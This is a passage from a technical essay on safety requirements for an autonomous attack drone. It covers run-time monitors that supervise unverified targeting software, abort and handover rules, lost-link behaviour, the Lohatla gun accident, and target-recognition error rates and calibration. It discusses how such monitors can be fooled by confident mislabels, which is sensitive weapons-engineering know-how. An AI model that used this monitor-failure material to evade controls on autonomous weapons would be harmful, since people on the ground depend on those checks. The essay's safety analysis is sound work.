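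In the standard, the unverified part is the complex function, which on the example aircraft is the software for searching, identification and attack planning. Four verified parts surround it. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, and a switch determines which output the aircraft follows. If the monitor finds a problem, a recovery function takes over, for instance by flying the aircraft home.

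The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Suppose the aircraft flies straight at the edge of the search area at 30 metres a second and can bank at 30 degrees. Its turning radius is

30² ÷ (9.81 × tan 30°) ≈ 160 metres.

The aircraft covers another 30 metres if the monitor and switch take one second, and its estimated position may be off by 20 metres. The trigger therefore has to lie at least 210 metres inside the boundary, or a little over 300 metres with a tailwind of 10 metres a second. A planner who draws the boundary right beside a village has to exclude the strip between the trigger and the boundary from the search.

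Nagarajan and colleagues require that, in every situation where the complex function operates, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, designers must provide it or prohibit operation. ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function, but the example aircraft would then have no recovery function whenever the link failed.

These conditions are harder to meet during the dive. An airliner should always have somewhere safe to go, but below a certain height the example aircraft can't pull out, so no recovery function can help. The monitor has to make its last useful check above that height and predict whether the strike will fall within the limits of place and time.

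The standard also lets the monitor return control to the complex function once that function behaves acceptably again. This is reasonable for steering but dangerous for permission to fire, because an aircraft near a boundary could lose and regain that permission several times a minute. A blocked attack should stay blocked until someone approves a new one.

### Keeping the monitor separate

A monitor gives little protection if the software it supervises can corrupt it. The Department of Defense describes a research aircraft whose flight control computer crashed during a ground test the day before a flight. Code with no safety role had overwritten safety data in memory. DSP-9 therefore calls for partitioning, the physical and functional separation of safety-significant software from everything else. In the department's example, a ground vehicle checks its stability on a different processor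 from the one that runs its unpredictable navigation software. Under the notes to DSP-10, the system should also keep copies of safety data in separate parts of memory and check that they match before using them.

Nagarajan and colleagues state that the monitor and the other protective parts need the level of assurance that the complex function's job requires. If identifying targets requires the most rigorous checking, the monitor that limits the identification software must pass that checking, although the software itself may then fall short. The method is attractive mainly because the monitor is simple enough to pass.

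Separate hardware adds weight and uses power. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a hardware monitor with a higher assurance level than the flight and swarm software, but only for drones above 10 kilograms. Unlike F3269, it also proposes passing fault information to the rest of the swarm, which can then replan. Makers of smaller drones will be tempted to run the monitor and the software it supervises on one processor, and would have to show that each keeps running if the other crashes.

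### From the ethical governor to current research

According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab are generally credited with the first working example of ethical machine reasoning, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons that they published from 2009. The governor was a separate module that vetoed any action that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled. If the action passed, the governor looked for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

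The governor was also supposed to keep force proportional. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference this requires. The governor would have to decide whether the damage it cannot avoid is worth the military gain, which is a different task from minimising damage. The survey does say that such systems can explain which constraint blocked an action, which would help an operator whose command the aircraft has rejected.

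Recent research has extended what monitors check. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) translates social, legal and ethical rules into a formal model that a separate program enforces while the system runs. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most existing filters focus on immediate dangers such as collisions. Its own filter checks whether a high-level command leaves the rest of the mission feasible, including whether the vehicle can still avoid restricted areas with its remaining budget. The example aircraft could use such a check, because an order to search the far corner may break no limit now but leave too little fuel to fly around the village on the way home.

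Researchers have also applied the method to fast jets. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers the use of control barrier functions, mathematical conditions for keeping a system inside a safe region, on the VISTA F-16 research aircraft.

### What a monitor can't check

The target-type check is much weaker than it sounds. The monitor only checks whether the reported label is on the permitted list, so a weather station mislabelled as a radar truck still passes.

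Under ASTM's standard, the protective parts may not directly use data from an unverified source. The input manager must first check the data, partly by comparing independent measurements with a known model of how the system behaves. This works well for position. If satellite navigation shows the aircraft jumping 500 metres in a second while its airspeed sensor reads 30 metres a second, at least one of the readings is wrong.

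The nearest equivalent for a target is to require that the camera and the radio receiver point to the same spot and that the object move no faster than a truck can drive. These checks would catch a label attached to the wrong place. But the weather station would pass both, because it emits radar signals from the spot where the camera sees it and, like a parked truck, stays still.

The department suggests setting confidence limits for a learned model and referring anything outside them to a person. This helps when the model's confidence is low, but it doesn't catch mistakes made with high confidence, and referral is impossible when the link is down.

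The monitor also has to trust its own limits. If the planners loaded yesterday's boundary, it will enforce yesterday's boundary perfectly.

### Calling off an attack

The designers have to list what the DSP-8 abort function can stop, because the right response differs between phases. During the search, the example aircraft can fly home, but once the warhead has armed, the aircraft must also disarm it. The Department of Defense adds that if one member of a group does not carry out a command sent to the whole group, the operator must be able to abort that member individually.

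Under OSP-10, the abort should be separate from the AI software and may need its own command path, so that one failure can't disable both normal control and the abort. A second receiver with its own power supply, connected directly to the monitor, would still work if the main computer crashed, but not if a hill blocked both radios. A specification that requires a separate path should therefore list the failures that path is supposed to survive.

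The abort control needs some protection against accidental use as well. The notes to DSP-15 suggest two independent actions in a set sequence, quick enough to complete before a mishap can occur. On the example aircraft, that condition is very hard to meet. The dive lasts ten seconds. Suppose the aircraft can pull out during the first six. A picture takes two seconds to reach the operator and a command takes two seconds to get back, which leaves

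6 − 2 − 2 = 2 seconds

for the operator to notice the ambulance, understand what it means and complete both actions. Even then, the ambulance has to be visible in a picture taken at the very start of the dive. An operator who takes a second and a half can stop the attack only for something that appears in the first half-second.

The operator's ability to abort during the dive would be nearly worthless, even if a specification could truthfully list it. A faster link or an aircraft that can pull out later would make it more useful. Without either, the programme should rely on the abort only before the dive and record the latest moment at which it works.

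### Handing control to another operator

An operator may have to transfer control to another operator because the aircraft is flying out of range, the workload is too high or the control station is under threat. The transfer can go wrong if both operators believe they have control, or if neither does.

OSP-12 sets out a sequence to prevent this. The first operator keeps control until the second has confirmed receiving all the data needed to operate the aircraft, and only then sends a message telling the second to take over. If the operators are in different places, they should establish two-way communication before they begin.

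The aircraft should also be required to acknowledge its new controller and reject later commands from the old one. A target approved before the transfer is particularly difficult to handle, since the second operator may never have seen the picture the first one used to approve it. The safest rule is for a transfer to cancel every approval that the aircraft hasn't yet acted on. Losing an occasional attack is less harmful than letting one person fire on another's approval.

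Aborts can follow a looser rule. For range tests and training, the Department of Defense suggests considering whether several operators should be able to stop the firing. There is a good case for extending this to handovers by letting either operator abort until the transfer is complete.

If a failing control station can't complete the sequence, the second operator may need to take control without the first operator's confirmation. The commander should decide in advance who is allowed to do that.

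### No-fire zones and the gun at Lohatla

DSP-5 concerns weapons that hit their own platform or other friendly systems. It calls for no-point and no-fire areas, which are directions in which a weapon must not aim or shoot. These areas can change during an engagement. In one of the department's examples, a self-defence weapon opened fire just after its own side launched another weapon, and the two collided.

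Designers can enforce such an area with a soft stop, which uses software or electronics to halt the weapon at a set angle, or a hard stop, which is a solid obstacle. An accident in South Africa shows why the difference matters.

On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns stood 20 metres apart at the army's training centre at Lohatla, firing at ground targets. Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007) that the gun on the far right stopped working and technicians repaired it while the others continued. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

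Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota's statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, while Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives the same number in one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. One-eighth of a second is hard to believe because it implies at least 120 shots a second from one barrel. But even two seconds would have left the crew almost no time to intervene.

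The gun had two firing modes. In electric mode, a computer kept the barrels within boundaries. In manual mode, crews aimed the gun and clamped the barrels in position. The crews were using manual mode that day, so the boundaries offered no protection when the gun began to swing.

Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that a board of inquiry found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa. The board recommended redesigning the guns for safer handling and testing them again before the army took them back. Engelbrecht reports that both the board and the police ruled out software and human negligence.

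The public has had to rely largely on the minister's summary. A spokesperson said the full report was unlikely to be released, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* shows that an opposition party was still demanding its release under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu.

Whether the gun had working end-stops is disputed. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that end-stops should have kept the gun within its arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power, but appeared to be missing. Before the inquiry reported, ITWeb also quoted Young as saying he had seen such a gun go out of control during earlier trials and knock down two steel poles with a rope strung between them. Young was an outside engineer, and his claims were not among the findings the minister announced.

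The broken connection is reason enough for hard stops. A strong enough stop works in either mode, whatever has failed upstream. It also protects the crew just after a repair, before anyone knows whether it worked.

The example aircraft has no turret, and there is no physical barrier at the edge of its search area. Its boundary is a soft stop that depends on navigation and software. The fuel load is the nearest thing to a hard stop, but it is a very coarse limit, because three hours of fuel at 30 metres a second would carry the aircraft 324 kilometres. The boundary software needs extra rigour because there is so little to back it up.

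### Losing the link

Under DSP-11, a system should move to a preconfigured safe state after a safety-significant failure, including the unexpected loss of its link. That state needs to be chosen carefully. The Department of Defense describes an unmanned boat that responded to a snapped steering cable by spinning until it ran out of fuel, and suggests a remote shut-off as an alternative. It also warns that an aircraft with no return points in its navigation software would keep flying out of range.

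The aircraft should distinguish a planned loss from an unexpected one. Hills will often hide the example aircraft for several minutes while it searches, and flying home every time would make it useless. After the operator has approved a target, however, two seconds of silence could reasonably count as a lost link. The approval version might behave like this:

| State | What moves it on | If the link is lost |
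|---|---|---|
| Searching, unarmed | Operator approves a truck | Searches until the time limit, then flies home |
| Target approved, unarmed | Valid arm command | Drops the target and resumes the search |
| Armed, not yet diving | Valid fire command | Cancels any fire command, disarms and flies home |
| Diving, able to pull out | Reaching the last pull-out point | Continues only while it sees the approved truck and the approval is valid |
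| Diving, unable to pull out | Impact | Cannot change course |
| Returning, confirmed unarmed | Landing, or a new order to search | Flies home |
| Returning, possibly armed | Landing in the disposal zone | Flies to the disposal zone |

Whether an armed aircraft should continue its dive after losing its link is debatable, because nobody can then call off the attack. The case for continuing is that the operator has already chosen the target, an abort command would rarely arrive in time even with a working link, and pulling out would leave an armed aircraft flying low over the area. The commander should decide before launch whether the aircraft will continue or pull out.

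### Ordered to fire, then cut off

The department's notes to DSP-11 contain a harder case. An aircraft has instructions to return to base if it loses its link. The link fails just after the aircraft, with its weapons powered, has received a command to fire, and then the link comes back. The department says the aircraft and its weapons should default to the "planned or expected state".

That wording is too ambiguous. The planned state after a lost link is a return to base, but someone could argue that the expected state after a fire command is an attack.

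On the example aircraft, the fire command arrives 16 seconds after the picture. The warhead arms, and the aircraft needs three seconds to turn towards the truck before it can dive. The link fails immediately after the command arrives. At second 18, after two seconds without a signal, the aircraft is armed but not yet diving. It cancels the fire command, starts to disarm and turns for home.

At second 19 the link returns. The approval has 11 seconds left, just enough to finish the turn and the ten-second dive, and all five command checks might still pass. The aircraft should still keep flying home. The operator's screen has shown a lost link, so the operator may believe the attack is over and may already have told a friendly patrol that it is off or assigned the truck to another weapon.

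The cancellation therefore has to be final at both ends. The control station may still hold copies of the fire command it was resending during the break, and the notes to DSP-11 suggest limiting how many times an undelivered message is resent and how long it remains valid. A stricter rule would void every arm and fire command issued before the break. Once back in contact, the aircraft should first report its position, the condition of its warhead and the cancelled attack. If the fuze confirms that it is unarmed, the operator can send the aircraft back to search. Another attack needs a new picture, a new approval, and new arm and fire commands.

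A computer restart in mid-air calls for similar treatment. DSP-7 requires a restarted system to establish a known, confirmed safe state, while DSP-11 suggests retaining information such as the last known state. The aircraft should retain any record that its warhead may be armed, but discard any fire command it received before the restart.

In the preset version, the designers allowed for link failure, so losing the link does not cancel anything. Regaining the link matters more, because the operator may then have only a few seconds to stop an attack. The aircraft should report any attack in progress before it sends its stored pictures and logs, and it should process an abort before any other message.

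## Writing requirements for telling targets from everything else

A run-time monitor can't correct a wrong label, so the specification for the example aircraft also has to state how good its identification must be, in terms a tester can check.

In precept DSP-6, the Department of Defense recommends a design that will "minimize the potential" for firing on friendly forces or an unintended target group. The precept's notes also require design features that prevent such an attack when no operator is watching. Each programme has to choose its own numbers, because "minimize" sets no threshold for failing a test and no design can fully meet "prevent".

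### Six parts of a testable requirement

Identification software uses a target profile, a stored description of what to look for, such as a vehicle's shape, heat and radar emissions. A requirement must also state what the software has to reject and how often it may be wrong. For the example aircraft, a full requirement could look like this.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Permitted class | Two named models of enemy military radar vehicle |
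| Excluded classes | Friendly radars, civilian radars, medical vehicles, lorries, buses, and anything the software doesn't recognise |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, no snow, visibility above 5 kilometres, camera 30 to 45 degrees below the horizon |
| Missed-target rate | At most 10% of the permitted vehicles the aircraft flies over |
| False-target rate | At most 4.5 in 100,000 of the other vehicles it flies over, with a separate limit for each excluded class |
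| Right to decline | No attack outside the operating conditions, when sensors disagree, or when the object is unfamiliar |

Testers cannot put "everything else" on a range, so the requirement should name the excluded classes, such as friendly radars, ambulances and fuel lorries. Decoys should have a separate limit because hitting one wastes a weapon, while hitting an ambulance kills people whom the law protects.

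The right to decline means the software may return "unknown", in which case the aircraft doesn't attack. The department's notes to DSP-14 call for this in one case, when the system detects a fault in its target classification. It should then alert the operator and stop selecting or engaging targets, even from groups that people configured beforehand. This would cover a dead camera but not software that confidently mislabels a weather station, because then the system has no fault to detect.

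A radar vehicle that the software declines to classify should count as missed. Otherwise a manufacturer could meet the false-target limit by having the software decline almost everything, and still report a low missed-target rate based on the few easy vehicles it did classify.

### Detection, classification and identification

Recognition happens in stages, each with its own errors. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) surveys target recognition using synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. It separates detection from classification, which assigns each detected object to a category. Identification also requires establishing whose object it is. The example aircraft may classify an object as a certain model of radar truck without determining which army owns it.

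An error rate means little unless the requirement names the stages it covers. Many experiments test only classification, by giving the software a small picture of one vehicle. An aircraft has to detect the vehicle first. If it detects 95% of radar trucks and classifies 95% of those correctly, it recognises only about 90% of all the trucks.

### Trading missed targets against false ones

Any recognition system has a threshold for how closely an object must match the target profile. A lower threshold misses fewer targets but accepts more non-targets. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) analyzes this tradeoff for a munition that sweeps an area once and attacks the first object it accepts as a target. In one example, the area contains one real target and, on average, 25 false ones.

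| Threshold | Recognises a real target | Accepts a false target | Attacks the real target | Attacks a false target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set for the most hits | 72% | 2.5% | 53.5% | 32% |
| Set to cap false attacks at 20% | 56% | 1.3% | 48% | 20% |

The cap cuts the chance of a false attack by more than a third and lowers the chance of success by about five percentage points. That seems a good trade-off, but the uncapped calculation would never produce it, because it counts a false attack only as a used munition. The harm to anyone in the wrong vehicle enters only through the cap, which the designer or mission planner sets. A manufacturer who tunes the software for "best performance" without a cap has treated that harm as zero.

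Kish and colleagues also let the threshold vary during the flight. Without a cap, the best schedule grows steadily less selective and ends in what they call a "go for broke" tactic, because there is no benefit in leaving an expendable munition unused. In their example, a varying threshold did at most 3.4 per cent better than a fixed one. The example aircraft, by contrast, can fly home, so its requirement should forbid loosening the threshold as fuel runs down.

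"False-alarm rate" also needs a stated denominator. Kish and colleagues count mistakes as a share of the false targets the munition encounters. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), a test method for counter-drone sensors, defines the rate as the share of all alarms that are false. The same system can score 1% under one definition and 69% under the other.

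### Two radar vehicles among 400 others

Suppose the search area holds 2 enemy radar vehicles and 400 other vehicles. The software detects 90% of radar vehicles and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, which sounds respectable. A full search should then produce

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true detections and 400 × 0.01 = 4 false ones.

The share of detections that are right, called precision, is

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 4) ≈ 31%.

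More than two detections in three are wrong, because the area holds 200 times as many chances to make a false detection as a true one. For 99% of detections to be right, the false-target rate *f* has to satisfy

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 400*f*) = 0.99, which gives *f* ≈ 0.000045.

That is about 4.5 in 100,000, or 220 times lower than 1%. Demonstrating a rate this low takes a very large number of test vehicles.

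The calculation assumes that the planners have counted the vehicles correctly, that the aircraft looks at each one exactly once, and that both rates hold for these vehicles in today's weather. The result is an average over many searches. If an aircraft meets the vehicles in random order and strikes the first one it accepts, it would be right about 35% of the time.

Circling produces more false detections if each pass brings a new chance of error. In that case, after three passes, the expected number of false detections rises to about 12 and precision falls to 14%. If the software makes the same mistake about the same vehicle every time, extra passes change little.

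Precision depends heavily on what else is in the area, even when the software stays the same.

| Radar vehicles | Other vehicles | True detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 1.8 | 4 | 31% |
| 2 | 40 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 82% |
| 20 | 400 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

The bottom row describes an afternoon when the radars have already left. The commander can improve precision by limiting the area to empty country. A manufacturer can also get a higher precision figure by testing on a range full of radar trucks, even though this doesn't make the weapon any better at telling targets from other objects.

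In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used financial data to measure how much a detector's precision, the share of its detections that are right, can fall when true cases are rarer. Their detector treated jumps in share-index prices as signs of official economic announcements. When every candidate date was a real announcement, all its detections were right. When 82% were real, 91% of detections were right, and when about 10% were real, only 18% of detections were right. Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5% for the last group. The same arithmetic applies to weapons, and Huang and colleagues conclude that validation on a pool rich in true cases is "close to no evidence" about a pool with few.

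An average false detection rate of 1% can also hide a much higher rate for the vehicles that matter most. Suppose the software accepts only 0.1% of 395 ordinary vehicles as targets but 72% of five that closely resemble the target, such as friendly radars and weather stations. It still produces about four false detections in 400 vehicles, or 1%, but nearly all of them are among those five. The requirement therefore sets a limit for each excluded class.

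Requiring two sensors to agree greatly reduces false targets if the sensors' errors are independent. With the same error rates for both, the false-target rate drops to 1 in 10,000 and precision rises to about 98%, though detection drops to 81%. If one in ten of the objects that fool the camera also fools the radio receiver, as a weather station might, precision is only about 80%.

### What a confidence score means

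Recognition software usually attaches a score to its answer, such as "radar vehicle, 94 per cent". A score between 0 and 100 isn't necessarily a probability. In a typical neural network, the last step exponentiates a raw number for each class and divides each result by the total of the results, so that the scores add up to one. This step doesn't tie the scores to how often the network is right.

A detector is calibrated if its scores match its record. In the example given by *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, checked a network that sorted 10,000 test images into vehicles and animals, and found its scores far too extreme. They fitted a correction that turns a score *x* into a calibrated probability:

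*p* = 0.89*x*^0.17 ÷ (0.89*x*^0.17 + (1 − *x*)^0.17).

For that network, a score of 94% corresponds to a probability of about 59%, and a score of 99.9% to only 74%. Another network would need different constants.

Calibration on a test set doesn't settle the matter, because the mix of vehicles changes in the field. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the adjustment for a new base rate, which is simplest in odds. Assume that the software is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the vehicles are radars. A score of 94% means odds of 94 to 6, or 15.7. In the search area, the odds that a vehicle is a radar are 2 to 400, or 0.005, instead of 1. The corrected odds are

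15.7 × 0.005 ≈ 0.078,

a probability of about 7%. An operator who reads "94 per cent" on the screen has no way to guess this, so the display should either show the corrected figure or leave the percentage out.

The correction works only if the mix of vehicles has changed but their appearance hasn't, a situation that *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) calls label shift. In war, both tend to change. Recalibrating also doesn't restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a test on images with artificial fog in which recalibration improved the scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

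Franck and colleagues propose a running chart that compares predictions with outcomes and raises an alarm when calibration worsens, for example because new kinds of vehicle have appeared. The comparison requires the true identity of each object. Testers can establish this at a proving ground, but after a strike behind enemy lines there may be nobody to inspect the wreck.

### Recognition under changed conditions

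Recent experiments show roughly how far performance falls in unfamiliar conditions. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models in two plain scenes. It correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in three cluttered scenes that weren't in its training data, where guessing would give 2.5%.

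Much of the original accuracy came from the vehicles' surroundings. On a standard test that draws training and test images from the same scenes, a network still identified the right vehicle model 63.3% of the time after Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image. In the new scenes, blanking out the surroundings raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. A larger network, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8% on the full images. A test range can therefore overstate the software's accuracy simply because its radar trucks always stand on the same gravel.

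Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle, averaging 57% when the nearest training images differed by 15 degrees in elevation, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Adding more training angles didn't help when the total number of images stayed the same.

A change of sensor or altitude has similar effects. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a vehicle detector on three sets of infrared drone images. Its mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for finding, labelling and locating objects, was 63.3 on familiar datasets, 50.8 on a new one with a similar view, and 25.6 on one filmed from much lower. Adding real infrared images from the new settings to the training raised the two lower scores to 67.5 and 52.3. Artificial infrared images, which the team generated from ordinary colour pictures, produced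 only part of that gain. If a system is expected to fight in a new region, its programme should therefore budget for collecting images there.

Camouflage hides the details that distinguish similar vehicles. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. Its score fell from 86.6 mAP on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones. These were mostly ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle remained visible, so the difficulty was mainly telling one type from another. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training raised the score to 69.9. Even training with crude black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from practice with partly hidden vehicles.

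Adding sensors can also help. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined infrared, polarisation and multispectral cameras on a drone, on the principle that camouflage can't suppress every physical trace at once. Their system reached 82.7 mAP on vehicles that filled about 0.02% of the image. This score doesn't show that it is better than the system Stein and colleagues tested, because Wang and colleagues used their own dataset and a more lenient version of mAP.

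Decoys show the difference between detecting an object and classifying it. In *A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system* (2026), an airborne sensor that flags anything with an unusual colour spectrum picked out an inflatable tank, a canopy, traffic cones and drainage grates. These were all correct detections of unusual objects, but none was evidence of a weapon. Deception generally works by supplying the features listed in a target profile, so a requirement should include at least one feature that is hard to imitate and should call for decoys to be tested as a separate class.

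Unfamiliar objects may be the most dangerous case, because software trained to recognize a fixed list of types tends to label any object as one of them. Shaya gave a network reference images at the test angle for 30 vehicle types but not for the other ten. When the nearest reference images of those ten were 45 degrees away, the network identified only 9% of their test pictures correctly and assigned 89.5% to one of the 30 types it had references for at that angle. If an ally introduces a new radar truck after the software is trained, the aircraft may well report it as an enemy model.

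A high threshold on the score doesn't reliably prevent this. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested a classifier with pictures of unfamiliar birds. The classifier accepted 16.3% of all the pictures as known species, but 44.2% of those with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

Shaya suggests a simpler safeguard. The aircraft's viewing angle is always available, so the aircraft can compare it with the angle of the nearest reference image for each candidate type and refer the decision to an analyst when the gap is large. If the link is down, the aircraft should decline to make the decision.

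Requirements for weather and light need a map of combinations, because a detector that copes with dusk or rain alone can fail when they occur together. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) holds the road scenes fixed and varies weather and light jointly to find the combinations in which a detector still meets a set requirement. The paper uses the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of targets found. For a weapon, mapping the missed-target and false-target rates separately would be safer, because precision changes with the number of other vehicles around.

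Software can fail by reporting false targets as well as by missing real ones. A missed radar truck harms nobody on the ground, but a false detection could. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites one road-scene detector whose errors on unfamiliar data were mostly misses. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that on one set of test images, 3% of detections were false when the detector had trained on images from the same dataset, and 76% when it had trained on other datasets. The targets were drones, not vehicles, but the result is reason enough not to assume that failures will be harmless.

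None of these scores can be converted into a false-target rate per vehicle encountered, so a manufacturer can't show compliance by citing an mAP of 85.

### Why silence doesn't prove an enemy

Friend-or-foe identification can show that an aircraft or vehicle is friendly, which pictures often can't. An interrogator sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on board the friendly aircraft or vehicle sends back a coded reply. A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend if the codes are secure.

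A missing reply is weak evidence that a target is hostile. The transponder may be broken, switched off, loaded with an outdated code or behind a hill. Jamming may block the exchange. Troops may deliberately keep their transponders silent because a transmission can reveal their position, and civilian vehicles have no military transponder at all. A missing reply contributed to one of the 2003 incidents in which US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

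In the search area, suppose that 10 of the 400 other vehicles are friendly, with transponders that answer 95% of the time, and that the other 390 are civilian. On average, half a friendly vehicle, 390 civilian ones and 2 enemy radars stay silent. The chance that a silent vehicle is one of the radars is

2 ÷ 392.5 ≈ 0.5%.

The aircraft should therefore treat a valid reply as a reason not to attack, and should not count silence as permission. The same applies to protective markings. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes an emblem for medical units and wounded soldiers that sensors could detect at several frequencies, because weapons increasingly strike from a distance with nobody nearby to check the target by eye. Such an emblem could save lives, but the law protects wounded soldiers equally if they don't have one.

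### What an object is and what its status is

Even a system that recognized every object correctly would only partly satisfy the legal rule of distinction, because a target profile describes an object and a person's protection often depends on what they intend or are still able to do. A rifle looks the same whether the soldier holding it is attacking or about to surrender, and a wounded soldier may lie in the same position as one taking aim.

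Vehicles are easier to classify, but a correctly classified radar truck may still be parked beside a school. A separate part of the requirement should cover the target's surroundings.

Designers can cover some of this with rules stricter than the law. The aircraft could hold fire whenever it detects people on foot within a set distance of the truck, or whenever a mapped school lies within the area its warhead could damage. Such a rule prevents some lawful attacks so that the software never has to determine whether anyone is surrendering or whether the harm would be excessive. It also has its own missed-detection rate, because people can be indoors or under trees.

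The department makes a similar distinction in its notes to DSP-14. Software may recommend human targets to an operator, but the operator must make the final decision, and letting software select people as targets autonomously would require a senior-level review. Target profiles of trucks and of people should therefore go through different approvals.

### Could machines discriminate better than people?

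The case for machines starts with how badly people can perform under strain. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, note that drone pilots suffer from fatigue, distress and overload, which slow their reactions and cause errors. Software doesn't tire or act out of revenge. It can also hold fire without risk to itself, whereas a frightened soldier may have to shoot first.

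People's expectations also affect how often they mistake other things for targets. The US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) examined the false alarms of human observers looking for targets in cluttered scenes. Among observers conditioned to expect many targets, false alarms rose with clutter. Another test, in which observers expected fewer targets, found no such relationship. IDA concluded that the observers' state mattered much more than the clutter.

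In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. The agreement between sources was weaker evidence than it seemed, perhaps because everyone already expected an enemy.

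Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting AI decide whether to kill. Ramos believes autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but not in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from context and behaviour, while software compares a picture with learned patterns.

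Parts of this argument are weaker than they sound. Recognition has improved with more data and better sensors, and in Ramos's own story, human judgment fails despite every advantage. But the child by the road is a real difficulty. If the picture is the same in all four cases, no amount of training on pictures will let a system tell them apart. A soldier might not know either, but can wait, shout a warning or remember that the school bus stops there, and a weapon that lacks those options must not fire.

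Another obstacle to proving that software can judge status is that measuring an error rate requires a correct answer for every test case. Testers can establish that a vehicle was a weather station, but often not what a person intended, and experienced commanders may disagree about whether a given harm was excessive. Even flawless software wouldn't close the gap in accountability that Zampaglione and colleagues describe. They say that using AI for value judgments may open this gap because legal and moral responsibility no longer fall on the same party.

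Whether a machine can discriminate lawfully therefore depends on the task. A commander who sends the preset aircraft over 400 civilian vehicles, knowing that two in three detections will be wrong, could hardly claim to be distinguishing civilians from military targets. The commander would have a much stronger claim if the same aircraft flew over an empty desert, looked only for military radars and held fire whenever it detected people nearby. In a town, software is more useful for stopping attacks than for starting them. If the operator approves an attack on a truck and the software detects a red cross on its roof, the aircraft should hold fire until the operator has looked again. If the software identifies a target but the operator sees only a truck, the operator should disregard the software's score.

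## Making the operator's consent an effective check

An operator's approval can prevent an error only if something could lead the operator to refuse. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

To catch a wrong target, the example aircraft's operator needs information that doesn't come from the identification software, and enough time to study it. Training must include cases where the software is wrong. The operator must also be free to refuse consent, which is hard if a superior treats every refusal as a lost opportunity. The display has to show how uncertain the identification is and what the weapon will do next.

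OSP-1, the precept on mission information, covers part of what operators need for their consent to be an effective check. The Department of Defense says that whoever controls the system should have information on the rules of engagement, available intelligence, weather, the distance to other systems and users, weapon and sensor status, and known anomalies. Two accidents in 2003 show what can happen when a crew has the authority to decide but little information with which to question the machine.

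### The Tornado

Patriot is a US Army air defence system. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, though batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

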